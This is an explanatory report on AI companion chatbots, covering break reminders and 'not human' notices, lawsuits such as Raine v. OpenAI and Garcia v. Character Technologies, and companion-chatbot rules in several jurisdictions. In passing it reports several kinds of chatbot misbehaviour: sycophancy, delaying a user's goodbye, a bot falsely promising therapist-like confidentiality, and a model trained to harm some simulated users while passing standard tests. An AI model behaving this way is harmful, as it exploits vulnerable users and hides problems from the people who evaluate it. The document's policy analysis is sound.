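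Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies use such patterns to decide when to step in. A company would respond to recurring combinations of behaviour, and more strongly as they build up. This would reach people whom a timer misses and leave many contented heavy users alone. But software would have to analyse people's most private conversations for signs of weakness, and a company could use the same information to keep them talking.

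### Break reminders and the wrong clock

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have compared chatbot users who see break reminders with users who don't. The closest evidence comes from gambling messages and social media prompts, which had little or no effect on use in most tests.

Reminders might work better in a chatbot than in a feed, because a conversation has natural pauses and a reminder could arrive just as the user has got what they came for. They might also work worse, because a person who has just described a painful argument wants to read the reply. OpenAI could find out by randomly withholding the reminder from some consenting users and comparing the two groups' total daily use, sleep and contact with friends over a month. Counting taps on "This was helpful" wouldn't show whether the reminder changed any of these.

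Session length may also be the wrong trigger for reminders. In a study by Milton and colleagues, participants who felt dependent on chatbots reported typically using them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and their use had grown more. The groups didn't clearly differ in session length. The team contrasts this with current laws on companion chatbots, which treat long sessions as the warning sign.

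The analysis counted only fairly large differences, so it may have missed a weaker link with session length. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports another survey, of 404 people, that did link longer sessions with loneliness, through problematic use. The surveys measured different things, and both relied on self-reports from a single point in time. Session length may matter more when people use chatbots for companionship, and frequency of use may matter more when they let chatbots make their decisions.

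A reminder based on session length would miss these frequent visitors, as Instagram's Take a Break did. A reminder based on the number of visits would reach someone who checks every message with ChatGPT before sending it, but it would also bother a programmer who asks 40 questions in a normal working day, because the count alone probably can't distinguish them.

### Notices that a chatbot isn't human

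New York and California instead require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the reasoning behind such rules is that people should become less attached if they remember that the chatbot can't feel anything.

Most people haven't forgotten that they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no AI label knew they had talked to an AI, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

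Knowing that a companion is artificial doesn't prevent attachment either. In the larger Reddit study by Namvarpour and colleagues, users who knew this still described guilt, obligation, grief and distress.

Two experiments provide good evidence against letting a chatbot pose as a human. Because both compared an honest label with a false one, they provide little evidence about whether it helps to repeatedly remind Replika users of something they knew when they installed the app. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes an online exercise, designed to create closeness quickly, in which 492 people took part. In the deeper conversations, participants felt closer to an AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. PsyPost's *Study finds users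 disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* similarly reports that people confide more in a chatbot when they think it is a person.

In the UW-Milwaukee article, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) similarly found that people on Reddit turned to chatbots partly because they could unburden themselves without owing anything in return. Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could therefore reinforce one of the reasons they become attached to it.

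A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could also hurt. It may deepen the loneliness of a person who feels that only a chatbot supports them. In the most extreme case, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. One young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in their last message.

The transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied make the milder version of this believable. One woman told her companion that she was sad to be confiding in an AI because she seemed to have no one else. Another became distressed when a chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. Neither case involved a pop-up, and a single last message can't show what a notice would have done. The arguments for harm and for benefit are both plausible but untested. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) listed cues about a chatbot's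 limitations among the measures that researchers still had to develop and test. Michigan State University (2026) reported that the two critics also called for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want to know when to show notices and when to hold them back, rather than abolish them. They expect notices to carry less risk in less emotional conversations. A notice shown every three hours could easily appear when a user is most distressed. It might still help a user who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious, although that person may need the chatbot to answer differently more than they need a label above its answer.

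People might pay more attention to a notice that told them something new. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive, even though fewer people remembered that message than remembered the plain AI label. A companion app could disclose that it earns more when people keep talking, or that its characters say they are sad at every goodbye. A trial could also test whether such notices weaken users' attachment.

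## Who is blamed in court when a chatbot user is harmed

A company that knows its chatbot makes some people dependent, and doesn't tell them, may have to defend that decision in court. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone by June 2026. In many of them, users or their families blame ChatGPT for a suicide or a mental health crisis. OpenAI responded to one family by saying that their son had misused the product.

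### Three claims and two defences

Most of these lawsuits use old legal claims that lawyers developed for physical products. If an electric heater tips over and sets fire to the carpet, the owner could sue for *negligence*. The owner would have to show that the manufacturer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care (perhaps by skipping a tip-over test) and so caused the fire.

A claim of *defective design* concerns the heater itself. The owner can often bring it under strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. In California, the owner can win by showing that the heater was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. The owner can also win by showing that the design caused the fire, unless the manufacturer proves that its benefits outweighed its risks. In a claim of *failure to warn*, the owner argues that the manufacturer knew or should have known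 about the danger and didn't tell buyers.

A company can meet a duty to warn with a label, which leaves the user to act on the warning. A company that loses a design claim is under pressure to change the product itself. American courts generally don't accept a warning as a substitute for a safer design the company could reasonably have used.

The manufacturer may answer that the owner misused the heater. In California, this defeats the claim completely only if the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and was the real cause of the fire. Drying socks on a heater is foreseeable, because every manufacturer knows that people do it. The manufacturer can also argue that the owner was partly at fault, in which case the jury divides the blame. If the damage is $1 million and the jury assigns 30% of the fault to the owner, the owner receives $700,000.

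### The Raine family's claims

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes the design and warning claims twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence. The table matches the legal claims to the family's allegations, as described in the legal summary *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*.

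| Claim | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI rushed safety testing and released GPT-4o with too few safeguards, although it could foresee the risk to vulnerable users |
| Defective design | Features that increased engagement, such as memory and human-like cues, made minors more vulnerable |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI didn't adequately warn teenagers and parents about psychological dependency and harmful answers |

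The family also alleges that OpenAI was able to detect a crisis like Adam's and intervene, but didn't. The law firm Tyson & Mendes considers this perhaps the most startling claim in the case. Such an intervention would have required nothing from Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint states that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

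In their amended complaint, the Raines also alleged that OpenAI had loosened its guidance to the model on conversations about suicide and self-harm at least twice in the year before their son died, in May 2024 and February 2025, Futurism reported. No court has yet tested the family's allegations. If the one about the guidance is true, it would greatly strengthen the design claim, because the family could point to an earlier version of OpenAI's own guidance as the safer alternative.

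### OpenAI's answer

In its formal answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Futurism, which quotes the filing, OpenAI argued that, to the extent anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also says the complaint quotes his chats selectively, TechSpot reports.

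The wording is harsh, but lawyers usually list every available defence when they answer a lawsuit, because a company that leaves one out may lose the right to use it later. The list therefore shows which arguments OpenAI wants to preserve, some of which it may drop before trial.

Two of OpenAI's arguments come from its terms of use. TechSpot reports that the company relies on its rule against asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. OpenAI also points to a clause in which users agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Such terms look like advice on healthy use when a company publishes them. Most people accept them with a tap when opening an account, and the chatbot usually keeps answering if they later break them. After someone is harmed, the company can cite the same terms as evidence that the user was at fault.

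This defense works reasonably well against a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard, but badly against someone in distress, for whom breaking the rule is a symptom of the problem. OpenAI would also struggle to show that it couldn't foresee such conversations, because its guidance from May 2024, before Adam's death, included instructions for how the model should handle them. OpenAI has also published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, but that came out after his death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew at the time.

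Many companies' terms of use also require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator, which can keep a case from reaching a jury. One of two Texas families suing Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, had its lawsuit paused during arbitration. In October 2025, after winning a partial award in the arbitration, the family asked the federal judge to let its negligence and strict liability case resume, according to Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025).

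### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Causation will probably be the hardest thing for the families to prove. According to a student post for a Minnesota law journal, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), negligence and wrongful death claims are likely to be decided on causation, with results that depend heavily on the facts of each case.

To prove causation in California, the families have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that ChatGPT was the only cause. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death, with some exceptions. This rule is an old legal form of individual-responsibility framing. A long chat transcript might help a family overcome it, because few other products keep a written record of their interactions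 with a person in the last months of their life. The transcript may also help OpenAI if it shows that the user was already in crisis or that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested seeking help.

### The coordinated cases

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", according to the *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases coordinated at the end of January, over the objection of one plaintiffs' lawyer. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12. One judge can now settle shared legal questions and disputes over evidence before any trial. The cases were still pending in October 2026.

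Eight of the cases appear in the motion that led to the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three were adults, so OpenAI's later protections for teenagers would not have applied to them.

Allan Brooks, another adult, survived. In his *Amended Complaint* (2025), published by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, he alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. He claims that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" and sold it "without a single warning". OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o gives the sycophancy claim some support, but Brooks still has to show that this flaw caused his breakdown.

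### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first of these cases to reach an important ruling concerned a companion chatbot. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) said that Character Technologies had designed its chatbots to seem human, gain children's trust and keep them "endlessly engaged" by replacing their relationships with people.

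The defendants asked the federal court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. Conway accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. This mattered because strict liability covers products, and the defendants had described the app as a service.

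Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so no jury heard the evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability and that the terms were not published. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts the number of cases at five, including Garcia's. In the Texas case, the parties told the court that the settlement would probably resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

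A settlement doesn't establish fault, because a company can have good reason to pay even when it expects to win. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of losing $20 million at trial and expects to spend $3 million on lawyers. Going to trial would cost it $9 million on average, so any settlement below that saves money. Settling also keeps internal emails out of open court. A family may accept because a trial could take years, would expose their child's private messages and might win them nothing. The amount is secret, though it might have given outsiders a rough idea of how strong each side thought its case was.

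The settlement also means no appeal court will review Conway's ruling. Other judges can follow it but don't have to.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred Garcia's claims. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The case settled before she decided that question.

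Courts have rarely made publishers pay for what a reader did after reading a book, so a ruling that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection would help the companies greatly. It might not end every case, because a family could still argue that the company should have closed a conversation its own system had flagged, which doesn't depend on whether any one sentence was lawful.

Section 230 protects an online service from liability for content that someone else provided. Unlike a forum post, which a member writes, a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. Stan writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case, so her ruling isn't an example. The defence might be stronger for a chatbot that repeats a passage from somebody's website, or perhaps for the parts of a Character.AI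 persona that a user wrote.

### Florida and eight other states

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan's summary of the complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, that it contributed to mass shootings and that some users killed themselves because of it. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants the court to hold Altman personally liable too, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars. Rinkerman (2026), a lawyer, reports that Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

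Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a private lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A widow suing over the same shooting has replied that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

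Blaming the user is more persuasive here than in Raine. The user was a gunman who killed other people, and courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's crime unless the company could have foreseen it. The case may therefore depend on what he typed and whether OpenAI's systems detected it.

Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, predicted that Florida's suit would become a template for other plaintiffs whether or not it succeeded. Six weeks later, on 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation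 of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to make users dependent.

A state that sues over misleading claims can often win without proving that a product caused a particular person's death, which is the hardest part of the Raine case. The state mainly has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive people. Such a suit also shifts attention from what the user did to what the company told the public, as in the states' trial against Meta. A company that loses might make fewer promises about safety and leave the product as it was, unless the court also orders changes.

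### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies had settled with some families but still faced other legal claims when it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a court filing attributed the company's cash shortage to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

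Computing costs look like a larger cause than the lawsuits. Bot Mutiny relays figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration, which the news site 404 Media obtained. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. In the first eight months of 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, still more than it had earned in its best month. It would have lost money even without the lawsuits, though they may well have discouraged investors from covering the losses.

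If the company goes bankrupt, US law automatically pauses most lawsuits against it, and claimants have to ask the bankruptcy court for a share of whatever money is left after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The pause generally doesn't cover other defendants, such as Google. It also doesn't usually stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, though the state can't simply collect the money it is awarded. The limits of the pause can be disputed. In the bankruptcy of the broadcaster Alex Jones, families of the Sandy Hook school shooting victims had to ask a judge to confirm that they could pursue his company's assets, as Bloomberg Law's *Sandy Hook Families Seek Court Approval to Chase Infowars Assets* (2025) reports.

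Families who are still suing Character.AI have little reason to expect full compensation. At an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the winning bid at more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to the technology. The total is $44.7 million in cash, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. The buyer may take over some of the debts, and insurers may pay some claims.

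They probably can't turn to the new owner either. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, before the auction raised the price. The contract required a court order finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, and it did not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules afterwards. The December announcement, however, describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards and promises that no under-18s' accounts will transfer.

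Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, counts 39 states and the District of Columbia in the coalition. He argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data. His article opens with a consumer group's test in which a Character.AI chatbot posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

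### Records, money and uneven rules

Lawsuits have already made companies disclose information they wanted to keep private. The figures on Take a Break came out in a trial, and Character Technologies' monthly losses came out because a bankrupt company has to disclose its finances to a court. The coordinated cases against OpenAI could produce more disclosures, since the plaintiffs can share one set of internal records. But a settlement can end disclosure early, as it did in Garcia's case, and judges often let companies keep documents sealed until trial.

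Companies have also changed their products while facing lawsuits. CNN notes that Character Technologies added pop-ups with mental health resources and later stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This ban went much further than the pop-ups, and the company introduced it without a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused these changes, because regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies.

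Litigation is a slow way to make rules, though. Garcia's case took more than a year to reach a secret settlement, and by then Character.AI had been available for over three years. Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI, in Florida's suit and the eight from October. One court might decide that ChatGPT is a defective product while another dismisses the case, and OpenAI would then have to guess what a safe design is.

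The cases that reach court are also the most extreme. A lawyer paid from the winnings can afford to take a case about a death or a psychotic breakdown, but probably not one about a student who can no longer start an essay alone or a man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends. Their losses are real but hard to price, and it would be very hard to prove that the chatbot caused them. Even if every family in the coordinated cases won, people like these would still have to rely on their own self-control or on rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

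## Rules that place duties on the product

New York, California, the European Union and China already have rules that apply before a chatbot has hurt anyone. Some provisions bind the company whatever the user does, but others only require it to show a message, so a company can comply fully and still leave users to protect their own wellbeing.

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), and China's is a set of interim measures that five government agencies issued in April 2026. The EU's AI Act regulates AI in general and has no separate category for AI companions.

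| Law | Services it covers | What triggers a duty | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (since November 2025) | AI companions, for users of any age | The day's first conversation; three hours of continuing use; signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Tell users they are not talking to a human; refer those at risk to crisis services | The attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
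| California, SB 243 (since January 2026) | Companion chatbots, with extra duties towards known minors | Offering a companion at all; a likeness to a human that could mislead; three hours of continuing use by a known minor | Keep a protocol against suicide and self-harm content; disclose that the chatbot is artificial; remind minors to take a break; restrict sexual content | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
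| EU AI Act (manipulation ban since February 2025, disclosure since August 2026) | AI systems on the EU market | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm; direct contact with people | Keep manipulative systems off the market; disclose that the system is an AI unless this is obvious | National authorities; for manipulation, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| China, interim measures (since July 2026) | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | Launch or major change; 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users; signs of dependence; two hours of continuous use; a request to leave | Assess safety; warn and remind users; let them leave at once | Internet regulators and other agencies; suspension, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

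### Which chatbots count

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion narrowly, as a system that simulates a human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three to qualify. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, even when a user talks to it about a divorce every evening.

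California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do. The law covers a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship across conversations, and it exempts bots that people use only for tasks such as customer service or technical help. The word "only" makes it much harder for a general-purpose chatbot to qualify for this exemption. China's measures exempt work assistants and question-answering services unless they also offer continuing emotional interaction.

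Definitions are an obvious target for lobbying. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some key products. A company can also change a product to fit an exemption. For example, it could take its chatbot outside New York's definition by stopping it from asking unprompted emotional questions. The company would be avoiding the rule, but the change might also do some good.

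### Notices that leave the user to act

Under the New York Legislature's *Section 1702* (2025), the three-hour notice only has to state that the user isn't communicating with a human. It needn't mention the time or suggest a break, although the governor presented it as a way to "interrupt extended use", according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so users can't sue if the company never shows the notice.

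California requires companies to suggest taking a break, but only to users they know are minors. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to notify every user every three hours, but only to tell them that the chatbot was artificial.

Three hours is also a long wait. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, OpenAI's voluntary reminder appeared after about half that time. The statute also doesn't define "continuing" interactions, so a company could argue that each new chat restarts the three-hour count, as a new chat apparently does for ChatGPT's reminder.

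China's interval is two hours, but accounts differ on who should receive the reminder. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rule, applies it to anyone who uses the service continuously for that long. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties it to users who show signs of excessive dependence. The translation is probably more reliable, because it puts the two-hour rule and the rule on dependence in separate sentences.

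All these notices are user-side tools that the law has made compulsory. No trial has tested them in chatbots, and similar messages had little or no effect on gambling or social media use in most tests.

### Provisions that bind the product

The clearest duty that the four laws place on a product is in Article 19 of China's measures. Once a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and can't hold the user by continuing the conversation. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the reply that delayed people most was a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, which would appear to breach the article. A regulator could check compliance as that team did, by saying goodbye 200 times and reading the replies.

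Article 10 goes further but is harder to enforce. It bars companies from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. A company could comply on paper by writing down a different goal, such as user satisfaction, and training the same chatbot. Article 8 partly addresses this, because it also forbids excessive pandering that induces emotional dependence and damages a user's real relationships, but the regulator would have to prove the damage.

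The EU's ban on manipulation has a similar weakness, because it applies only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A reply that delays someone by 82 seconds hardly meets that test. Months of such replies to someone who is withdrawing from their friends might, but the authority would have much the same difficulty proving causation as the families suing OpenAI. A company can breach the ban unintentionally, since it covers techniques that have the "objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting someone's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, although a lawyer might argue that it counts as a "social situation".

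California's strongest provision is about suicide. A company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and it must publish the details. The provision doesn't limit users' attachment to the chatbot or the time they spend with it.

Penalties matter as much as wording. China's maximum fine is about $30,000, roughly what Character.AI spent on computing every three hours in 2026. The power to suspend a service is a far more serious threat. China's measures also require training data to conform to "socialist core values", so a country that wanted to adopt the rules on dependence would have to separate them from the censorship.

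### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent. On 30 November 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it.

Several bills would change that. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but it had not become law by the end of November.

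In June the House passed a wider package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, reports that the package left out the duty of care that senators call essential. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) calls that duty, as applied to social media, the main difference between the chambers. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

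Two newer bills deal specifically with chatbots. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

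The states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that the resulting patchwork could complicate compliance without protecting children. In her view, many of the bills copy measures that failed on social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. She prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls.

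### Protective defaults

Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require child safety "by design". The simplest way to meet that requirement is to turn protections on by default. Parental controls like those Ambrose favours can also help, but only in families that use them.

A regulator can check default settings in minutes by opening a test account for a fictional 15-year-old and noting which settings are on. But a company could comply with the rule with little effect on use, either by setting a daily limit of six hours or by setting a strict limit and inviting the teenager to lift it every week.

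Meta's teen accounts are good evidence that people keep defaults. There is less evidence that defaults reduce use, and TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which was on by default, barely reduced it. A law would do more if it specified what happens when a teenager reaches the time limit and required companies to report how many minutes teenagers spend on the app afterwards.

### Limits on attachment features

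The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) would bar companies from offering minors a dozen "unsafe" features. These include claiming human emotions, flattering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings, making emotional appeals and encouraging secrecy.

Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the bill passed the legislature in June, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the governor vetoes it. The headline overstates the ban, because a company could still offer a 15-year-old a chatbot without these features. But the bill covers far more products than New York's existing law. It applies to almost any chatbot that holds a conversation, and exempts customer service, research and technical assistants only if they can't discuss anything else. Companies would also have to check users' ages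 before offering the features to anyone, which would create privacy problems.

Testers could measure compliance by sending the same few hundred messages from teenage accounts before and after each update and counting the banned replies. Claims to have feelings, such as "I missed you", are easier to count than flattery, because reviewers will disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery. A company could also remove the phrases that testers look for but keep the warm tone.

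Some items on the list have much stronger evidence than others. Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment supports restricting a persona that seeks a relationship. Support for the flattery rule comes from single conversations, after which people were more willing to return to a chatbot that had flattered them. The rule on memory has the weakest support, because memory had almost no effect on attachment in Kirk's experiment. The rule would stop a chatbot from using personal or health information that a teenager gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, so a teenager with a nut allergy would have to mention it again every day.

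The bill may also miss the most effective way of delaying a goodbye, which is to hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say. Its ban on emotional appeals would cover a plea not to leave, but the hint works through curiosity, so a company could argue that it isn't an emotional appeal. China's rule on leaving is better here because it forbids any obstruction of the user's exit.

### A ban on retention as a training target

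An early version of California's SB 243 would have regulated engagement directly. It would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern slot machines use. The clause was still in the bill when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed it, but it isn't in the final law.

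A ban on retention as a training target would go further, because it would apply to how the company trains its model. None of the laws or bills described above explicitly contains such a ban. New York's S. 9051-B restricts outputs that optimise engagement, but only where this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so it would place little restriction on a company whose guardrails are weak.

To check compliance with a full ban, a regulator would need to see what the company rewarded in training and which metrics it used to choose between finished versions of a model. A rule limited to training would not cover the choice between versions, the step at which OpenAI chose the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users liked it in live tests.

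Even full access might not be enough, because a company can replace retention with something that rises alongside it. In the earlier worked example, a style of reply that ends when the task is done scored 0.80 on user ratings, while one that invites more talk scored 0.78. With no weight on retention, the first style wins. Suppose the company now adds the share of users who feel that the chatbot understood them, with a weight of 0.5, and that this share is 0.60 for the first style and 0.66 for the second. The totals are:

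- 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.10 for the style that ends
- 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.66 = 1.11 for the style that invites more talk

The company has obeyed the ban and launched the same chatbot. These numbers are invented, but the substitution is realistic. In Kirk's experiment, warm versions made people feel much better understood but were not noticeably more helpful.

The published experiments show that training for engagement increases use, but they don't show that removing engagement from the training formula would reduce harm. Retention also partly reflects quality. A ban would probably work best alongside a requirement to measure what happens to heavy users after each update.

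### Testing, publication and audit

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to evaluate the safety of their chatbots for minors and publish the results. To show how many children could be harmed, it cites a survey in which 86% of those aged 9 to 17 used AI, about a quarter of them daily. It thinks a law requiring this could have led OpenAI to catch the missing crisis referrals that Common Sense Media found in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI disputes part of that finding.

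China already requires something similar. A company must assess its service before launch, when it adds human-like features, and when it reaches a certain size. The assessment covers emergency responses, training data, the number and ages of users, and how long they spend on the service. Provincial regulators review the reports each year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that the company has completed the assessment before listing the app.

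The easiest way for a company to pass a testing requirement is to write an easy test. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well on its automated evaluations because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Williams and colleagues also trained a model that behaved badly towards a small group of simulated users while its scores on standard tests stayed normal. A test can also find a problem without leading to any change. When a voice model's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, OpenAI published the figure and called it a slight regression. A law that requires testing but sets no pass mark would allow this.

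Both sides of this debate support publication, since Ambrose also lists transparency among her priorities. What companies publish matters more than how much. From July 2027, California will require an annual count of how often each company referred users to crisis services. The count will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in crisis or if the company gets better at noticing them. A company could also raise it by showing a hotline to users who mention dying only as a figure of speech.

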